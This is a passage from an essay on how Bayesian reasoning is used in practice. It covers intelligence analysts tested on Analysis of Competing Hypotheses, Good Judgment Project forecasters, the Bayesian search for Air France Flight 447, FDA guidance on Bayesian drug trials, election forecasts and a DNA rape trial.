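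Whether B should win depends on what the ratings mean, which ACH does not specify. Suppose that 2 means an item would be 90% probable if the hypothesis were true, 1 means 70%, 0 means 50%, −1 means 30% and −2 means 10%. The five items together are then 2.5 times as probable under A as under B, so if the two hypotheses started out equally probable, A is now 71% probable. If −2 means 2% instead of 10%, B is 67% probable. Heuer's rule therefore works when a single contradiction nearly rules out a hypothesis, but most evidence in intelligence is not that decisive. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule came from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's point that a single counterexample, such as a black swan, refutes a universal claim, such as "all swans are white". Hardly any single report could refute a specific claim such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon".

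The scoring can also lead analysts to different conclusions when they see the evidence in almost the same way. Suppose five items count mildly against A and three count more heavily against B. One analyst rates each of the first five −1 and each of the other three −2. Her totals are −5 for A and −6 for B, so she favors A. Her colleague agrees with her about every item but saves −2 for extreme cases, so he rates all eight −1. His totals are −5 for A and −3 for B, so he favors B.

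ACH has no step for base rates either, though an analyst can add a base rate to the table as an item of evidence.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to take their scheduled training in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) before the test and to use the method on it. The other half used whatever approach they liked and took the training afterwards.

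The problem concerned a detainee from an invented region with four tribes. The Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts also learned how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40, were in each tribe, and which of them the detainee had. A truth serum guaranteed that his answers were true. Assuming conditional independence, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 8% for Acanda, 15% for Bango, 46% for Conda and 31% for Dengo. The base rates are essential because the 12 clues alone slightly favour Acanda, the least probable tribe.

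Analysts who used ACH missed the correct probabilities by 26 percentage points on average, while those who did not use it missed by 21. Random guesses would have missed by 33. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 2 points better with ACH to 11 points worse. The result is weak evidence that ACH does harm, but fairly good evidence that it gave no large benefit on this problem. ACH also did not help analysts put the tribes in the right order, which its defenders might say is its purpose.

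Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored all 12 clues and gave the base rates as the answer would have been off by about 10 points, less than half the average error of the better group.

Much of the trouble was that the analysts' probabilities were incoherent. The detainee had to belong to exactly one of four tribes, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. The totals averaged 154% in the control group and 177% among the ACH users. The same analysts gave nearly coherent answers when they judged only whether he came from a friendly tribe or a hostile one. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect, in which people give a possibility more total probability when it is split into parts. The effect is a problem for any method that begins by having analysts list more hypotheses.

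ACH did help the analysts judge how useful each clue was. The ACH users' ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the controls. Yet the ACH users who rated the clues best were hardly more accurate than the rest. They had learned which evidence mattered, but the scoring rule they used to combine it wasted that knowledge. Edwards would have had a computer combine the evidence.

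### Correcting the answers afterwards

An agency can also correct analysts' numbers without changing how they reason. Mandel and colleagues "coherentized" each analyst's answers, replacing them with the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the correction takes five points off each. This cut the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Dividing each number by the total instead cut it to 13.

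Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts then reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below where it had started. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts did not help. It had helped in an earlier study of general knowledge, perhaps because the more coherent people in that study also knew more of the facts.

The 61% reduction in error is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging many random answers after the same correction would reduce error by about 60%. That average would give each tribe about 25%, missing the correct probabilities by about 13 points, compared with 33 points for raw guesses. Averaging reduces errors largely by pulling extreme answers towards the middle, and on this problem the middle was not far from the truth. Even the 9-point error that 50 analysts achieved together is about what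 one person could have achieved by copying the base rates.

Averaging did extract some knowledge. As the groups grew, the analysts' average ordered the tribes more accurately, while the average of random answers did not. Averaging is also easy, and agencies could do it with estimates they already collect, although forecasting tournaments better show how much it helps on real questions. It works best when people make their estimates separately, unlike colleagues coordinating on a draft, so that their mistakes can cancel.

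### Teaching analysts to draw trees

Training is more promising if it shows people how to lay out the numbers. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel taught 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school to draw sampling trees, which show probabilities as counts of cases.

A standard medical problem shows why counting cases helps. Of women aged 40 who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. In an often-cited study, 95 of 100 physicians overestimated the probability of cancer after a positive result by a factor of about ten. Counting cases gives the right answer. Of 1,000 women screened, 8 with cancer and 95 without it test positive, so just under 8% of women who test positive have cancer.

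Most of Mandel's trainees saw a version about detecting insurgents. Before and immediately after the lesson, they solved eight problems about people who were equally likely to belong to Group A or Group B. In one, the person had an attribute found in 42% of Group A and 2% of Group B. The correct probabilities are 95% for A and 5% for B. Someone who confuses the probability of the evidence given the group with the probability of the group given the evidence will answer 42% and 2%, which add up to 44% instead of 100%.

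The trainees' two probabilities added up to 91% on average before the lesson and 99% after it. After Mandel excluded variation due to the other factors in the design, the lesson accounted for 14% of the remaining variation in these totals (partial eta squared = 0.14). On problems where the usual confusion would make the totals too low, the totals rose from 83% to 95% (partial eta squared = 0.20). The share of trainees who always chose the group they had given the higher probability rose from 53% to 83%, although the lesson had not mentioned choices.

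Mandel also counted how many of each trainee's pairs of answers added up correctly. The average rose from 56% to 75% (the paper prints these two figures the wrong way round). He reports an effect size of 0.91 standard deviations, but the standard deviations were 31 to 42 points, so a rise of 19 points is closer to half a standard deviation, which is still a good improvement for a short lesson.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because every trainee took the lesson and the second set of problems had the same structure as the first. Mandel did not test whether the improvement lasted. In earlier experiments by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer, people who had learned to draw such pictures did as well five weeks or three months later as right after the lesson, while people who had learned to apply the formula had mostly lost their gains.

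Some Canadian intelligence courses have since adopted the lesson. Mandel was cautious about its use because analysts mostly express probability in words and base few of their assessments on evidence with known probabilities. Trainees who master the trees may therefore rarely be able to use them at work.

### Later tests and the case for ACH

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with a worksheet that breaks Bayes' theorem into separate factors. Neither method improved accuracy, and neither dealt well with correlated evidence.

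Defenders of ACH have had little evidence to offer. Mandel and colleagues quote a claim in a 2009 American government manual that ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, but the manual cites no study. A 2017 review also concluded that ACH was effective and its evidence base highly credible. One of the few earlier experiments, from 2008, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) in people who were not analysts, but not in analysts.

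A better defence of ACH is that the experiments are unrealistic. Analysts seldom get evidence in exact percentages or a complete list of hypotheses, so the tribes problem may have tested ACH on a kind of problem it wasn't meant for. Mandel and colleagues accept that their task was artificial, but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a less clear one.

That reply is effective against the claim that ACH helps people combine evidence, but weaker against the claim that ACH makes analysts think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, or leaves a record that colleagues can challenge. The tribes experiment could not detect either benefit, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses and each analyst worked alone. Fisk's trial on the Sino-Soviet border dispute suggested that a written record was the most useful part of the Bayesian method too.

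### Known likelihoods and a closed list

The same limitation applies to any conclusion about Bayesian methods. In the urn, tribe and mystery-person problems, the researchers provide the likelihoods and every possible hypothesis, so the remaining work is mostly arithmetic. A computer would have solved the tribes problem instantly and perfectly, but only because someone had already done the work analysts find hardest. In 1962, by contrast, nobody could tell the CIA what percentage of governments about to receive Soviet missiles would first quarrel with Moscow.

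Even the correct answer to the tribes problem assumes that the 12 characteristics are conditionally independent, although in most real populations education is correlated with income, and age with employment. An analyst who took these correlations into account would have been right to give those clues less weight, but she would have scored lower for it. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and say they found no sign that anyone reasoned this way. Software that helps analysts build Bayesian networks, which map how items of evidence depend on one another, is meant to deal with this problem.

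Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used more realistic evidence. They gave 227 people reports that varied in source reliability and information credibility, as an analyst's reports do. But the researchers still chose the two hypotheses whose probabilities the participants judged.

These experiments give mixed evidence on why analysts seldom calculate. Trained analysts who were given every number did worse than the base rates alone, which counts against the idea that people's informal habits usually reach the same answer as Bayes' theorem. Calculation would help a great deal on problems like that. But intelligence agencies rarely get such problems, and the experiments can't show what would happen if analysts also had to come up with the numbers themselves. They also don't test whether any method helps people notice that the true explanation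 is missing from their list, as it would have been if the detainee had come from a fifth tribe. In that case, every analyst in both groups would have been wrong, and a calculation using Bayes' theorem would have given a wrong answer too.

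## What forecasting tournaments show about updating

The researchers in the tribes experiment supplied every hypothesis and likelihood, but forecasters in a tournament are given neither. They answer questions about real events, find their own evidence and revise their probabilities whenever they like until the question closes. This produces a series of dated probabilities from one person on one question, which researchers can score. Intelligence agencies and newspapers rarely keep such records.

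### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence, ran a tournament in which five research teams forecast hundreds of events. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, explains that most questions concerned geopolitics, took between a month and a year to resolve, and could reasonably be given a probability between 10% and 90%. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

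The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues describe its scoring in *Small steps to accuracy*. The project used Brier's original scale, which doubles the version explained earlier, so scores run from 0 to 2 and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Each forecast stood until the volunteer changed it, and the project averaged the daily scores. Volunteers who ignored important news for a month therefore scored worse on every day of that month. Volunteers who answered at least 25 questions received gift certificates worth $150 or $250 a season, but the project paid nothing extra for accuracy.

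The project's combined forecasts beat IARPA's control group, with Brier scores 60% lower in the first year and 78% lower in the second. These figures come from *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* excerpts the book at length.

Part of the advantage came from training, and the evidence for this part is the strongest because the project assigned training at random. About half the volunteers took a roughly hour-long course, which improved their accuracy by 8–10% in each of the four seasons. The course taught them to find base rates, average several sources and update on news. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* also lists Bayesian updating among the course's topics. Since volunteers learned all of this together, nobody can attribute the improvement to the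 Bayesian part specifically.

Forecasters also did better in teams, which were 23% more accurate than individuals on average, according to a finding Kokotajlo quotes. By Tetlock and Gardner's figures, ordinary teams beat the crowd by about 10%. Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts on an event and the price serves as its probability, beat ordinary teams by about 20%. Teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15–30%, but a commenter at Econlib (2015) objected to this comparison because the two groups differed in talent as well as method.

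After each season, the project named the most accurate 2% of volunteers superforecasters and put them into teams together. About 70% remained superforecasters the next year, so luck cannot explain most of their success. They were more accurate when forecasting 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were at 100 days.

Finally, the project combined its volunteers' answers statistically. It gave more weight to people with good records and then "extremised" the average by pushing it towards 0% or 100%, for example from 70% to 85%. Like the corrections Mandel and colleagues applied to analysts' answers, these steps came after people had finished thinking.

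Bayes' theorem explains why extremising can work. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each then finds separate evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so someone who had all three would reach odds of (7/3)³, a probability of about 93%. If all three people had read the same article, 70% would be right. How far to move the average away from 50% therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which the project had to estimate.

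### One question from start to finish

Kokotajlo summarises Tetlock's advice to forecasters, and the South China Sea question shows how someone might follow it. The numbers below are invented.

A forecaster asked on 1 January whether a fatal clash will occur that year starts with what Tetlock calls the outside view, which is how often such events happen. If fatal clashes occurred in four of the past ten years, her first estimate is 40%. She reads the question closely to avoid answering a simpler one by mistake, such as whether China is becoming more aggressive. Then she considers the inside view, which is the particulars of the case. A neighbouring country has just told its patrols to board foreign fishing boats. She thinks this is about 1.5 times as probable in a year with a fatal clash as in a year without one, which raises her estimate to 50%. Before settling on that figure, she tries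 to argue the opposite case. On superforecasters' forums, a "red team" often does this for the group.

Nothing happens for the first six months, which is also evidence. If a death is equally likely at any time, a probability of 50% for the whole year falls to 47% after one quiet month, 44% after two and 29% after six. In July a patrol ship rams a fishing boat and injures two men. She judges this twice as probable if someone will die by December as if nobody will, so she raises her forecast to 45%. The next day the two governments announce talks, which she judges only 0.7 times as probable if someone will die as if nobody will, so she lowers it to 37%.

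A real superforecaster would probably make similar updates without writing down the ratios. Tetlock and Gardner write, in a passage from their book that Farnam Street's *Gradually Getting Closer to the Truth* reprints, that many superforecasters know Bayes' theorem well enough to apply it but seldom do the calculation. They say these forecasters care more about the idea behind it, "constantly updating in proportion to the weight of the evidence". Tetlock and Gardner don't say how many forecasters this describes, but they knew them well.

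Their observation that forecasters rarely used formal updating in the tournament counts against a purely institutional explanation of why people seldom calculate. Everyone there had to state numbers, the project scored all of them, and many of the best forecasters knew the mathematics, so formal updating would have been common if fear of checkable numbers were the main obstacle. Forecasters still lacked the inputs, since nobody can look up how often countries change their patrol rules before a fatal clash, and they may have doubted that multiplying guesses would improve on their judgement.

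Superforecasters made finer distinctions than the seven official bands of likelihood allow. Mellers rounded forecasts to test whether this detail mattered. According to the book, rounding to the nearest 5% made superforecasters less accurate, while rounding to the nearest 20% reduced regular forecasters' accuracy only slightly. Kokotajlo adds a correction from readers that the figure for superforecasters may be 10%. With either figure, some revisions too small to change a word such as "likely" carried information.

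### Small steps, often

Atanasov and colleagues studied how revising relates to accuracy in 515 forecasters who worked alone and had each revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. They measured people's revising habits on one half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, so that lucky guesses could not produce a link between the two. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, and changed their estimates by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, whom the researchers analysed separately because they worked in teams, made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points.

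Splitting the 515 at the median for each habit gives four groups, with these average Brier scores:

| | Frequent revisions | Infrequent revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Small revisions | 0.292 | 0.394 |
| Large revisions | 0.374 | 0.432 |

Making small updates and updating often seem to work differently. Forecasters who made small updates were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Those who updated often started no better than anyone else but improved as the question went on. Forecasters who re-entered the same number tended to be slightly less accurate.

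Small updates are mostly a sign that a forecaster's starting estimate was good, and shrinking updates does not in itself make forecasts more accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with every update shrunk by up to 30%, the Brier scores of the final forecasts got worse by up to 4%. Making the updates 20–30% larger improved the scores, but only by 0.3%.

Training made people's revisions about 12% smaller on average. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the benefit of training. That estimate is less certain than the benefit itself, because they randomised the training but not the size of the revisions.

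The mix of questions also matters. About three-quarters of them depended on timing, such as whether something would happen by a deadline, and ended with no change. On such questions, a forecaster gains accuracy by gradually lowering the probability of change as the deadline approaches, as in the South China Sea example. On the remaining questions, the link between small steps and accuracy was weaker and not statistically significant, though only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them to be included.

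### A test that needs no right answer

Nobody knows what the correct probability of a fatal clash was in July 2013, so researchers cannot check a revision directly against Bayes' theorem. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) proposed an indirect test. They reasoned that a Bayesian who changes her mind a lot should, on average, also end up a lot more certain.

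One measure of a forecast's uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement can be measured as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

For example, someone waiting to see whether two coin tosses both land heads starts at 25%, with uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, she goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.50² = 0.3125. The first toss is equally likely to go either way, so her expected movement is the average of the two, 0.1875, which equals her initial uncertainty.

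The general result follows from the martingale property. For a revision from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A Bayesian whose current probability is p expects q to equal p on average, so the expression averages zero. It is positive on average for someone who tends to slide back towards 50%, as people do when they forget part of what they knew.

One series of forecasts proves little about how well someone updates. Atanasov and colleagues illustrate their measures with a forecaster who gives Bashar al-Assad a 25% chance of losing Syria's presidency by May 2020, then moves to 45% and then to 9%. Assad stayed in office, so the final step is to 0%. Although her changes look erratic, her total movement, measured as the sum of their squares, is 0.178, slightly less than her initial uncertainty of 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75).

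Over many questions, the test can detect errors that a calibration check misses. For example, a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest piece of news, but interprets that news correctly, is calibrated. The test still detects her error, because her forecasts swing back and forth without her ever becoming surer.

Augenblick and Rabin compared movement with the fall in uncertainty across 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%, and the same people tended to move too much in both halves of the year. Random slips in entering numbers could explain this only if they were implausibly large, typically about 13 percentage points for a belief near 50%. Brown and Chan (2025) found in *How Much Can I Make?* that Americans' expectations about their own wages moved 418% more than the Bayesian benchmark. Tournament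 forecasters are much closer to that benchmark, although the two datasets differ in many ways besides skill.

Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came even closer to the Bayesian benchmark. Across more than 286,000 sporting events, movement was 4.6% too high, and only 1.2% too high without the smallest trades. This doesn't show that the bettors were Bayesian, since their errors can cancel out in a market. The average also combines overreaction early in matches with underreaction later, which fits Augenblick and colleagues' finding that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The baseball site Fangraphs, which calculates each team's chance of winning from the results of similar past situations, had 7% too little movement. Even an algorithm can fail the test, for instance if it uses a detail of the score in one inning and ignores it in the next.

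Atanasov and colleagues ran the same test on their forecasters. People who took large steps moved far too much, while those who took small steps came very close to the benchmark. This is compatible with their other result, that slightly larger steps would have improved most people's final forecasts, because forecasters can move back and forth too much and still finish too near the middle of the probability scale. Augenblick and Rabin show that neglecting one's prior has this effect in the long run, so many of the volunteers may have been neglecting theirs.

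### Bayesian habits or hard work

Superforecasters can look like informal Bayesians because they start from base rates and revise their forecasts gradually. When the project asked trained forecasters which principles they had applied, the use of comparison classes was the only one associated with significantly better accuracy. Some effective altruists and rationalists recommend a "Bayesian mindset" for decisions in general. Its followers restate an opinion as a prediction of something they would observe, give it a probability, and then weigh the possible outcomes by how much they value them. To find the probability, they imagine a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Someone who would refuse to buy it for $80 or to sell it for $20 has at least narrowed the probability to between 20% and 80%.

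Even enthusiasts admit that the full Bayesian calculation is too unwieldy for most decisions and that the approach has little track record. Much of the approach would also suit anyone who thinks in probabilities. Reasoning is distinctively Bayesian, even informally, when it combines a prior with the strength of the evidence, and a forecaster can do well without doing that.

*Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* explains superforecasters' success more simply, by frequent updating, time spent, intelligence and a search for ways to improve, most of which predict success at almost anything. The tournament also gave people regular scores to learn from, and averaging their forecasts removed many of the remaining errors. Small updates don't have to come from Bayesian reasoning either. If a forecaster has averaged five articles that each suggest 30%, and a sixth suggests 60%, her new average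 is 35%, and she hasn't used a likelihood ratio to get it.

The evidence from Atanasov and colleagues partly supports each account. Frequent updaters logged in more and clicked on more news links, so much of their advantage seems to come from effort. Forecasters who updated in small steps did not follow more news links, but they scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning. They apparently used information better, which is consistent with informal Bayesian reasoning but also with any other good way of combining sources.

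An experiment could test whether forecasters average or update as Bayesians. Researchers could tell forecasters who are at 50% that a reliable source puts an event at 70%, and then that a second reliable source, with separate evidence, also puts it at 70%. Someone who averages will stay at 70%. A Bayesian will go to about 84%, but will stay at 70% if the second source is only repeating the first. Researchers could also give everyone the same file of evidence, so that nobody gains by searching harder, and ask for likelihood ratios as well as probabilities. If superforecasters' revisions matched their own ratios more closely than other people's revisions matched theirs, the Bayesian account would be much stronger. Another trial could compare an hour's training in likelihood ratios with an hour's training in searching and averaging. The tournament can't show which method forecasters used, because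 they recorded their probabilities but not how they weighed each piece of news.

### A prediction market for analysts

US intelligence had a prediction market on a classified network that only government analysts could use. Tetlock has said that the Good Judgment Project beat it by 25% or 30%. Some of that gap may come from the statistics, because the comparison was between the project's weighted and extremised forecasts and a market price. The result is therefore weaker evidence than people sometimes assume that amateurs relying on public news forecast better than professionals with access to classified information.

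Researchers also disagree about whether the market itself beat the agencies' ordinary reports. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner reported that the market's probabilities were on average 11 percentage points closer to the truth. Since the reports seldom contained numbers, they had asked five analysts who had not worked on the reports to supply probabilities. For each question, an analyst first gave a personal forecast, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied. Later the analyst updated both figures.

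Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalysed their data and found that the readers' own forecasts were about as good as the market's:

| Forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own, updated at the end | 0.150 |

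Mandel argues that the readers could not put their own opinions aside. Their personal forecasts correlated at 0.52 with their readings of the reports, and the readers who forecast best also made the reports look most accurate. If so, Stastny and Lehner's results reflect the judgment of the five readers as much as the accuracy of the reports.

The correlation alone doesn't prove that, because two sensible forecasts of the same event should resemble each other anyway. Stastny and Lehner accepted that the readers' personal opinions had some influence but thought the effect small. Mandel's stronger point is that the result depends on who reads the reports, since the five readers' own accuracy varied widely. The updated forecasts in the last row don't show that lone analysts beat the market either, because the difference was not statistically significant and the readers had by then seen newer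 information. Still, the reports left five professionals guessing at the probabilities, a fault that market prices don't have. Mandel proposes a cleaner trial, in which analysts using ordinary methods answer the same questions as the market.

Better evidence might not have been enough to change practice. Very few analysts cited the market in finished reports. In 2021 and 2022, researchers interviewed US national security professionals about why the agencies had not built crowd forecasts into their reporting. The main barriers to emerge were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the platforms could do. The interviews were too few to show which mattered most, but the first two recall what happened to the Defense Intelligence Agency's percentages in the 1970s. IARPA also develops tools but does not run them once they are mature, so another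 office has to take over even a successful one. One interviewee suggested the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, and three said without being asked that the Department of Defense would be a bad choice.

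## Cases where evidence was weighed by explicit calculation

Many of the best tournament forecasters knew Bayes' theorem but seldom calculated with it. In a few fields, such as search planning at sea, drug testing and election forecasting, people do carry out the whole calculation, and others act on the answer. People also tried it in an English rape trial and in a public debate on the origin of COVID-19, but it settled much less there.

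### The search for Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The aircraft reported its position by satellite every ten minutes, so the BEA, the French air accident investigator, could work out that it had crashed within 40 nautical miles of its last reported position. The search area was about 5,000 square nautical miles of ocean, some 14,000 feet deep.

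Aircraft and ships took almost six days to find any debris. Two ships then spent a month listening for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. In August 2009, a sonar search of an area the ships had not covered also failed. The BEA next asked oceanographers to trace floating debris and bodies back along the estimated currents. The oceanographers discarded the paths they considered outliers and drew a rectangle north-west of the last position as a "95% confidence zone". Sonar teams searched the rectangle in the spring of 2010, then areas south and west of it, and found nothing.

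The BEA then commissioned a map of the probability that the wreck lay at each point. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the analysts started from three accounts of the crash. The first treated every point in the circle as equally probable. The second drew on nine earlier accidents involving loss of control at cruising height, all of which had ended within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble began. The third traced recovered bodies back to where they might have entered the water. After discussions with the BEA, the analysts gave the first two accounts a weight of 35% each and the third only 30%, because the currents were so uncertain. These weights were judgements, since nobody had a set of similar crashes from which to calculate them.

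They represented this prior as 75,000 possible locations and updated it after each failed search:

new weight of a location ∝ old weight × probability that the search would have missed a wreck there

The analysts thought that sonar would detect a wreck 90% of the time, so they cut the weight of any location it had searched without success to a tenth. If an area had a 20% chance of containing the wreck, a failed sonar search would reduce that to about 2%. They were puzzled that the first six days of surface search had failed, because they had calculated that the search aircraft should have spotted something. They therefore allowed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons.

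The beacons caused the most trouble. Records from earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving. Allowing for this, the analysts estimated that the ships would have had a 77% chance of hearing at least one beacon within range, so the silence cut the weight of those locations to 23% of its earlier value. They doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map, which assumed that both had failed. In 2011 a new search started near the centre of the circle and found the wreck within a week, in a high-probability area of the second map and in waters where the ships had listened thoroughly. One beacon was still attached to its recorder, and it made no sound even when the BEA connected it to a charged battery.

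Stone and colleagues later wrote that they should have calculated the probabilities of the wreck's location and of beacon failure together. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the wreck lies where the ships listened, a 20% chance that both beacons are dead, and a 90% chance that the ships would hear working beacons in that area. After a month of silence, the chance that the wreck lies there falls to 53%, and the chance that the beacons are dead rises to 47%. If sonar then searches everywhere else and finds nothing, the chance that the wreck lies where the ships listened rises to 92%, and the chance that the beacons are dead rises to 67%, because a wreck in that area would probably have been heard if its beacons were working.

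Stone and colleagues concluded that failing to use a Bayesian approach in 2010 had delayed the discovery by up to a year, but they were judging their own method, and nobody can rerun the 2010 search. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, asked whether a Bayesian analysis of the information behind the 2010 rectangle would have given a different answer. He also pointed out that the new search would have failed too if the analysts had ruled out the area around the flight path as already searched. Much of the success therefore came from suspecting the beacons, and the analysts then used Bayes' theorem to calculate how far that suspicion should change the map.

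### Drug trials and their regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, published draft guidance on Bayesian trials in January 2026. According to the agency's summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the draft covers trials that use a Bayesian analysis to reach their main conclusion about safety or effectiveness. In its announcement, the FDA said these methods can help companies end a trial early, choose doses and use data from earlier studies. The FDA considers them especially valuable for rare and childhood diseases, which have few patients to recruit.

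Using data from an earlier trial can change whether a new one succeeds. Suppose 40% of children with a rare disease improve without treatment. A company gives its drug to 20 children, and 12 improve. The company agreed in advance that the trial would succeed if there was at least a 97.5% probability that the drug's true improvement rate was above 40%. If the statisticians start by treating every possible rate as equally probable, that probability is 96.5%, and the trial narrowly fails. But in an earlier trial, 60 of 100 adults improved. If the statisticians count those adults as the equivalent of ten children, six of whom improved, the probability rises to 98.7% and the trial succeeds.

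But children may not respond as adults do. If the drug does nothing for them, a trial that uses the adult data this way will still succeed 5.7% of the time, compared with 2.1% for a trial that ignores them. A regulator needs to know this before the trial starts. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the draft as requiring companies to justify their priors, define success, work out in advance how the design would perform, often by simulation, and make their computations open enough for the agency to review. The FDA is willing to accept a Bayesian answer, but it also wants to know how often the design would produce wrong answers, a traditional concern in significance testing.

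Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the FDA has long accepted Bayesian methods for certain products. Medical devices are the main example, and the agency issued guidance on Bayesian device trials in 2010. Bayesian methods have had a limited role in the pivotal trials that decide whether a drug wins approval. Drug companies had trial data and statisticians all along, so a lack of either is a poor explanation for the difference. A company about to spend years on a trial has a strong reason to choose a method it knows its regulator will accept. If uncertainty about acceptance was the obstacle, Bayesian drug trials should become more common now that the FDA has said what it wants.

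### Election forecasts

News organisations and independent forecasters publish probabilities for American elections, and some calculate them with Bayesian methods. In April 2026 The Economist launched a model of the midterm elections that used polls, fundraising and other data to simulate every race 25,001 times. *Our prediction model for America's midterm elections* (Segger, 2026) reported that it gave the Democrats a 19 in 20 chance of winning the House of Representatives. On 3 August, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) put that chance at 85% and their chance of winning the Senate at 55%. It forecast that they would win 230 House seats, with a range of 211 to 253. FiftyPlusOne combines several models and describes its approach as Bayesian. Not all the other forecasters use that label, and running thousands of simulations doesn't by itself make a model Bayesian.

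Election modellers can estimate their likelihoods from past elections, which show how far polls usually miss. Silver Bulletin, for example, trains its model of congressional and governors' races on both midterm and presidential years. Past elections also show how far polls tend to miss in the same direction. Suppose ten polls give a candidate an average lead of two points, and each has a typical error of three points. If the errors are independent, she has a 98% chance of being ahead. If the polls also share an error of typically three points, perhaps because the same kind of voter refuses to answer all of them, her chance is only 74%. Without past elections, a modeller would have to guess which figure to publish.

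Forecasters also find out on a known date whether they were right, but one election provides limited evidence about whose model is better. FiftyPlusOne's author says that his model for The Economist beat its competitors in the 2020 presidential race, and that his House and Senate model at FiveThirtyEight beat other forecasters and the prediction markets in 2024. He adds that his 2024 presidential model gave Donald Trump about a 30% chance of winning the popular vote, while two markets gave about 25%. Trump won it, which favours the model over the markets by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, about as weak as the evidence from the Israeli finance minister's remark. The hundreds of House races held on the same day add less evidence than the same number of independent races would, because one national polling error can affect them all.

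Nobody has to accept an election forecast. A reader who distrusts it can ignore it, and officials count the votes regardless.

### A jury and a formula

Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, describe the 1995 trial of Denis Adams for rape in an English court. His DNA matched semen from the victim, and the prosecution's expert said that a random man had a 1 in 200 million chance of matching. The defence argued that 1 in 20 million, or even 1 in 2 million, might be more appropriate. Apart from the DNA, the only evidence against Adams was that he lived nearby. The victim had failed to pick him out at an identity parade, and he hardly fitted her description of her attacker. A former girlfriend gave him an alibi, which the prosecution did not challenge.

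The defence was concerned that the DNA figure would overwhelm the evidence in Adams's favour, which had no numbers attached, as Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?* recounts. It therefore had a statistician show the jury how to combine all the evidence by Bayes' theorem. The illustration began with prior odds of 200,000 to 1 against guilt:

| Evidence | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Odds of guilt afterwards |
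|---|---|---|---|
| DNA match | 1 | 1 in 20 million | 100 to 1 |
| Victim's description and failure to identify him | 0.1 | 0.9 | 11 to 1 |
| Alibi | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.6 to 1 |

Odds of 5.6 to 1 are a probability of about 85%, which many people would consider too low for a conviction. Using the prosecution's match probability raises this to 98%, and using a match probability of 1 in 2 million lowers it to 36%.

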